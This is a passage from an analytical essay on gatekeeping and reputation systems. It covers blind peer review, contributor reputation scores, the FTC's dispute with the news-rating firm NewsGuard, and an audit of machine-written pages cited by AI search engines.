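The half-point gap is an assumption, and there is little clean evidence for its real size. Merton reported that six American universities awarded 22% of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but trained 69% of the doctorate holders who later won Nobel prizes. That suggests a reader can learn a lot from the source, but those universities also had more money and attracted the most promising students and the most attention. In 2025, merge rates held up better for repeat contributors to open source than for one-time contributors, but the maintainers deciding on merges could see who had sent each contribution.

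Most records have this flaw. Suppose a reputation system starts everyone at 0.5 and counts each report short of "reject" as a good item. At the rates Huber and colleagues found, Smith would average 0.73 and Inoua 0.37 after ten reports each on equally good papers. A reader who consulted the scores would take them as solid evidence that Smith's work was better.

Showing reviewers the authors' names does not always favour the most prestigious authors. Tomkins and colleagues describe an earlier experiment at the *American Economic Review*, in which Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers to be reviewed with or without names. Authors at middle-ranked institutions, foreign authors and authors outside academia did better when reviewers could see their names. Acceptance rates for authors at the top and bottom institutions hardly differed.

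### Ratings of news sites

Few readers can keep records on thousands of senders, so many rely on someone else's list. The list's keeper can steer attention and money without publishing anything itself. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, sells its ratings to consumers and advertisers, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Extends Ad Boycott Probe a Judge Said Violates Free Speech* (2026). Advertisers may use them to avoid appearing beside false stories, so a low rating can cost a site income. A new site without a rating may be no better off than an account nobody has vouched for.

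In April 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, filed a complaint against the advertising agencies that place most large companies' ads. The FTC alleges that the agencies used their trade associations to agree on common "brand safety" standards, under which sites with "misinformation" risked becoming ineligible for advertising altogether. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had accused NewsGuard in 2024 of leading boycotts of conservative media.

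NewsGuard denies political bias and pointed out in a petition to the agency that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, and the conservative Daily Caller higher than the liberal Daily Kos (NewsGuard, 2026). Those examples show that conservative sites can score well, but NewsGuard picked them, so they cannot rule out a bias on average. A fair test would have people check a random sample of each site's stories without knowing where they came from.

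In May 2025 the FTC demanded nearly all of NewsGuard's records since 2018, and NewsGuard handed over more than 41,000 pages. In February 2026 NewsGuard sued the agency, arguing that it was being punished for its journalism (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*). The FTC replied that NewsGuard could not show retaliation (Foretek, 2026, *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation*).

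In April the FTC settled with the agencies Dentsu, WPP and Publicis and withdrew its demand. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, the settlement bars the agencies from directing clients' money based on a news outlet's "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the client explicitly asks. Omnicom, another large agency, had accepted similar terms in 2025 as a condition of a merger. A proposed order against Havas would cover the last of the six biggest agencies, according to the FTC.

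In April a judge refused to suspend the merger condition because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, and the company appealed. In October an appeals court panel questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about that harm (Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*). In a related case, a judge blocked the FTC's demand for records from Media Matters, an advocacy group that had reported on ads beside pro-Nazi posts on X (MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard*).

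Both sides have a point about power over lists. If all the large agencies shared one standard, a mistake in it could cut a site off from most big advertisers at once. But an order that restricts an agency's choice of criteria goes further than one that forbids agencies to agree on them, because it gives the government a say in which private lists people may use. An outlet or a rating company can switch agencies much more easily than it can switch governments.

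### The sources that AI search engines choose

AI search engines also vet sources, but they don't publish a list. They answer a question by reading web pages and citing some of them, so most users see only the pages the engine picked. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They collected 26,266 distinct pages that the engines cited and used the AI-text detector Pangram to check the 19,154 whose text they could retrieve.

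About 16% of those pages were probably machine-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure seems to count pages whose text the researchers could not retrieve, so its true share may be higher. In a sample of articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, Pangram labelled 31% as human, which suggests it missed some of the cited pages too. A machine-written page can still be accurate, and the audit did not check whether the pages were accurate.

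The audit offers some evidence that well-known sources supply less machine-written text than the rest. The 25 most-cited sites, which include Wikipedia and the medical archive PubMed Central, received 23.8% of all citations but supplied 2.9% of the machine-written pages. If the retrieved pages are typical, about 2% of citations to those sites led to machine-written text, compared with about 20% of citations to other sites. The comparison is rough, because the engines determined which sites were in the top 25.

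An engine that cited only those 25 sites would avoid nearly all the machine-written pages. Out of every 100 citations, it would drop about 15 to machine-written pages and 61 to human-written ones. It would also entrench 25 of the 7,675 sites.

The engines currently do something in between, citing a few sites often and 59% of sites only once. A small publisher may therefore get a citation, but it can't learn why it got one or why it didn't get another. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention companies that try to influence the choice by publishing AI-written "best of" lists that rank their own brand first, hoping an engine will repeat them. One of the sites with the most machine-written pages in the audit describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool", so some of the engines' answers cite another AI's answers.

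### Checks on incumbents and list-keepers

Merton wrote in 1988 that cumulative advantage widens gaps until countervailing processes dampen them. A list-keeper can build in such processes. A useful one would get Bo read, stop Ada from relying on her past record, or both.

Several competing lists would help Bo. If ten projects each have a 5% chance of opening a stranger's patch, the chance that at least one opens his is about 40%. Competition also limits the damage from mistakes, which a shared list spreads to everyone who uses it. However, it gives a bad sender more chances to get in somewhere. These benefits disappear if the list-keepers copy one another, and copying takes less work than checking.

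Vouches that expire limit Ada's advantage. If each new item reduces the weight of earlier ones by a fifth, it takes about eight bad patches, instead of 58, to bring her score down to 0.10. A fixed expiry date has a similar effect but creates work. At three minutes per person, a project with 200 vouched contributors would spend ten hours a year on renewals. Busy members may well renew everyone without looking, much as Fellows of the Royal Society once signed certificates. Expiry would also remove honest people who contribute rarely, and it would do nothing for Bo, whose score has nothing in it to expire.

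Portable records weaken a list-keeper's hold over contributors, because someone who falls out with one site can take their record to another. But senders would show only their good records if they could. Someone with eight good items and two bad ones on one site, and one good and nine bad on another, could show only the first record and score 0.75, although the combined record scores 0.45. To prevent this, the sites would have to link a person's accounts, which personhood credentials are designed to make impossible. Portable records also help Ada more than Bo, since she would start ahead at each new project while he has no record to bring.

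An appeal could get Bo's patch read, but he would have to write the appeal, and appeals are as easy to generate as patches. If 95 bad items and five good ones are all appealed, and each appeal takes half an hour, the maintainer spends the 50 hours that the gate was meant to save. Appeals suit lists whose exclusions are few but have serious consequences, such as a rating that costs a news site its advertisers. Even then they can be slow. NewsGuard reached an appeals court seventeen months after the FTC's demand, and the hearing was about temporary relief.

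Published criteria tell excluded people what to change and let outsiders check whether a list-keeper applies its rules evenly. According to Abufarha (2026), in *NewsGuard Technologies v. Federal Trade Commission*, NewsGuard fully discloses its criteria, and critics and defenders can argue about its scores. The AI search engines offer nothing similar. But senders can also imitate whatever a list-keeper rewards, and a language model can write a convincing page of editorial standards in seconds. It makes sense to publish criteria that are hard to fake, such as a history of correcting errors, and to keep the signs of spam private, as Clarke does at Clarkesworld.

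Hiding names at the second stage, after a reader has used the source to decide what to open, has the best evidence behind it. It stops a famous name from improving the verdict, and the resulting records measure the work more accurately, which makes the next round of vetting fairer. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 21,535 articles at 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of its papers if reviewers could see names. The study allowed for each conference's size, age and reputation, but conferences that hide names may also welcome newcomers in other ways.

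The method doesn't help Bo unless he gets through the first stage. It is also hard to use in open source, where a maintainer has to discuss a change with its author and know who will look after it. Reviewers can also ask a language model who wrote an item, and the model is more likely to identify Ada than Bo. Hiding names reduces accuracy most when only one person reads each item. In the earlier example, the name would have added just 0.14 standard deviations with four readers, so an editor who can get several readers loses little accuracy by hiding it.
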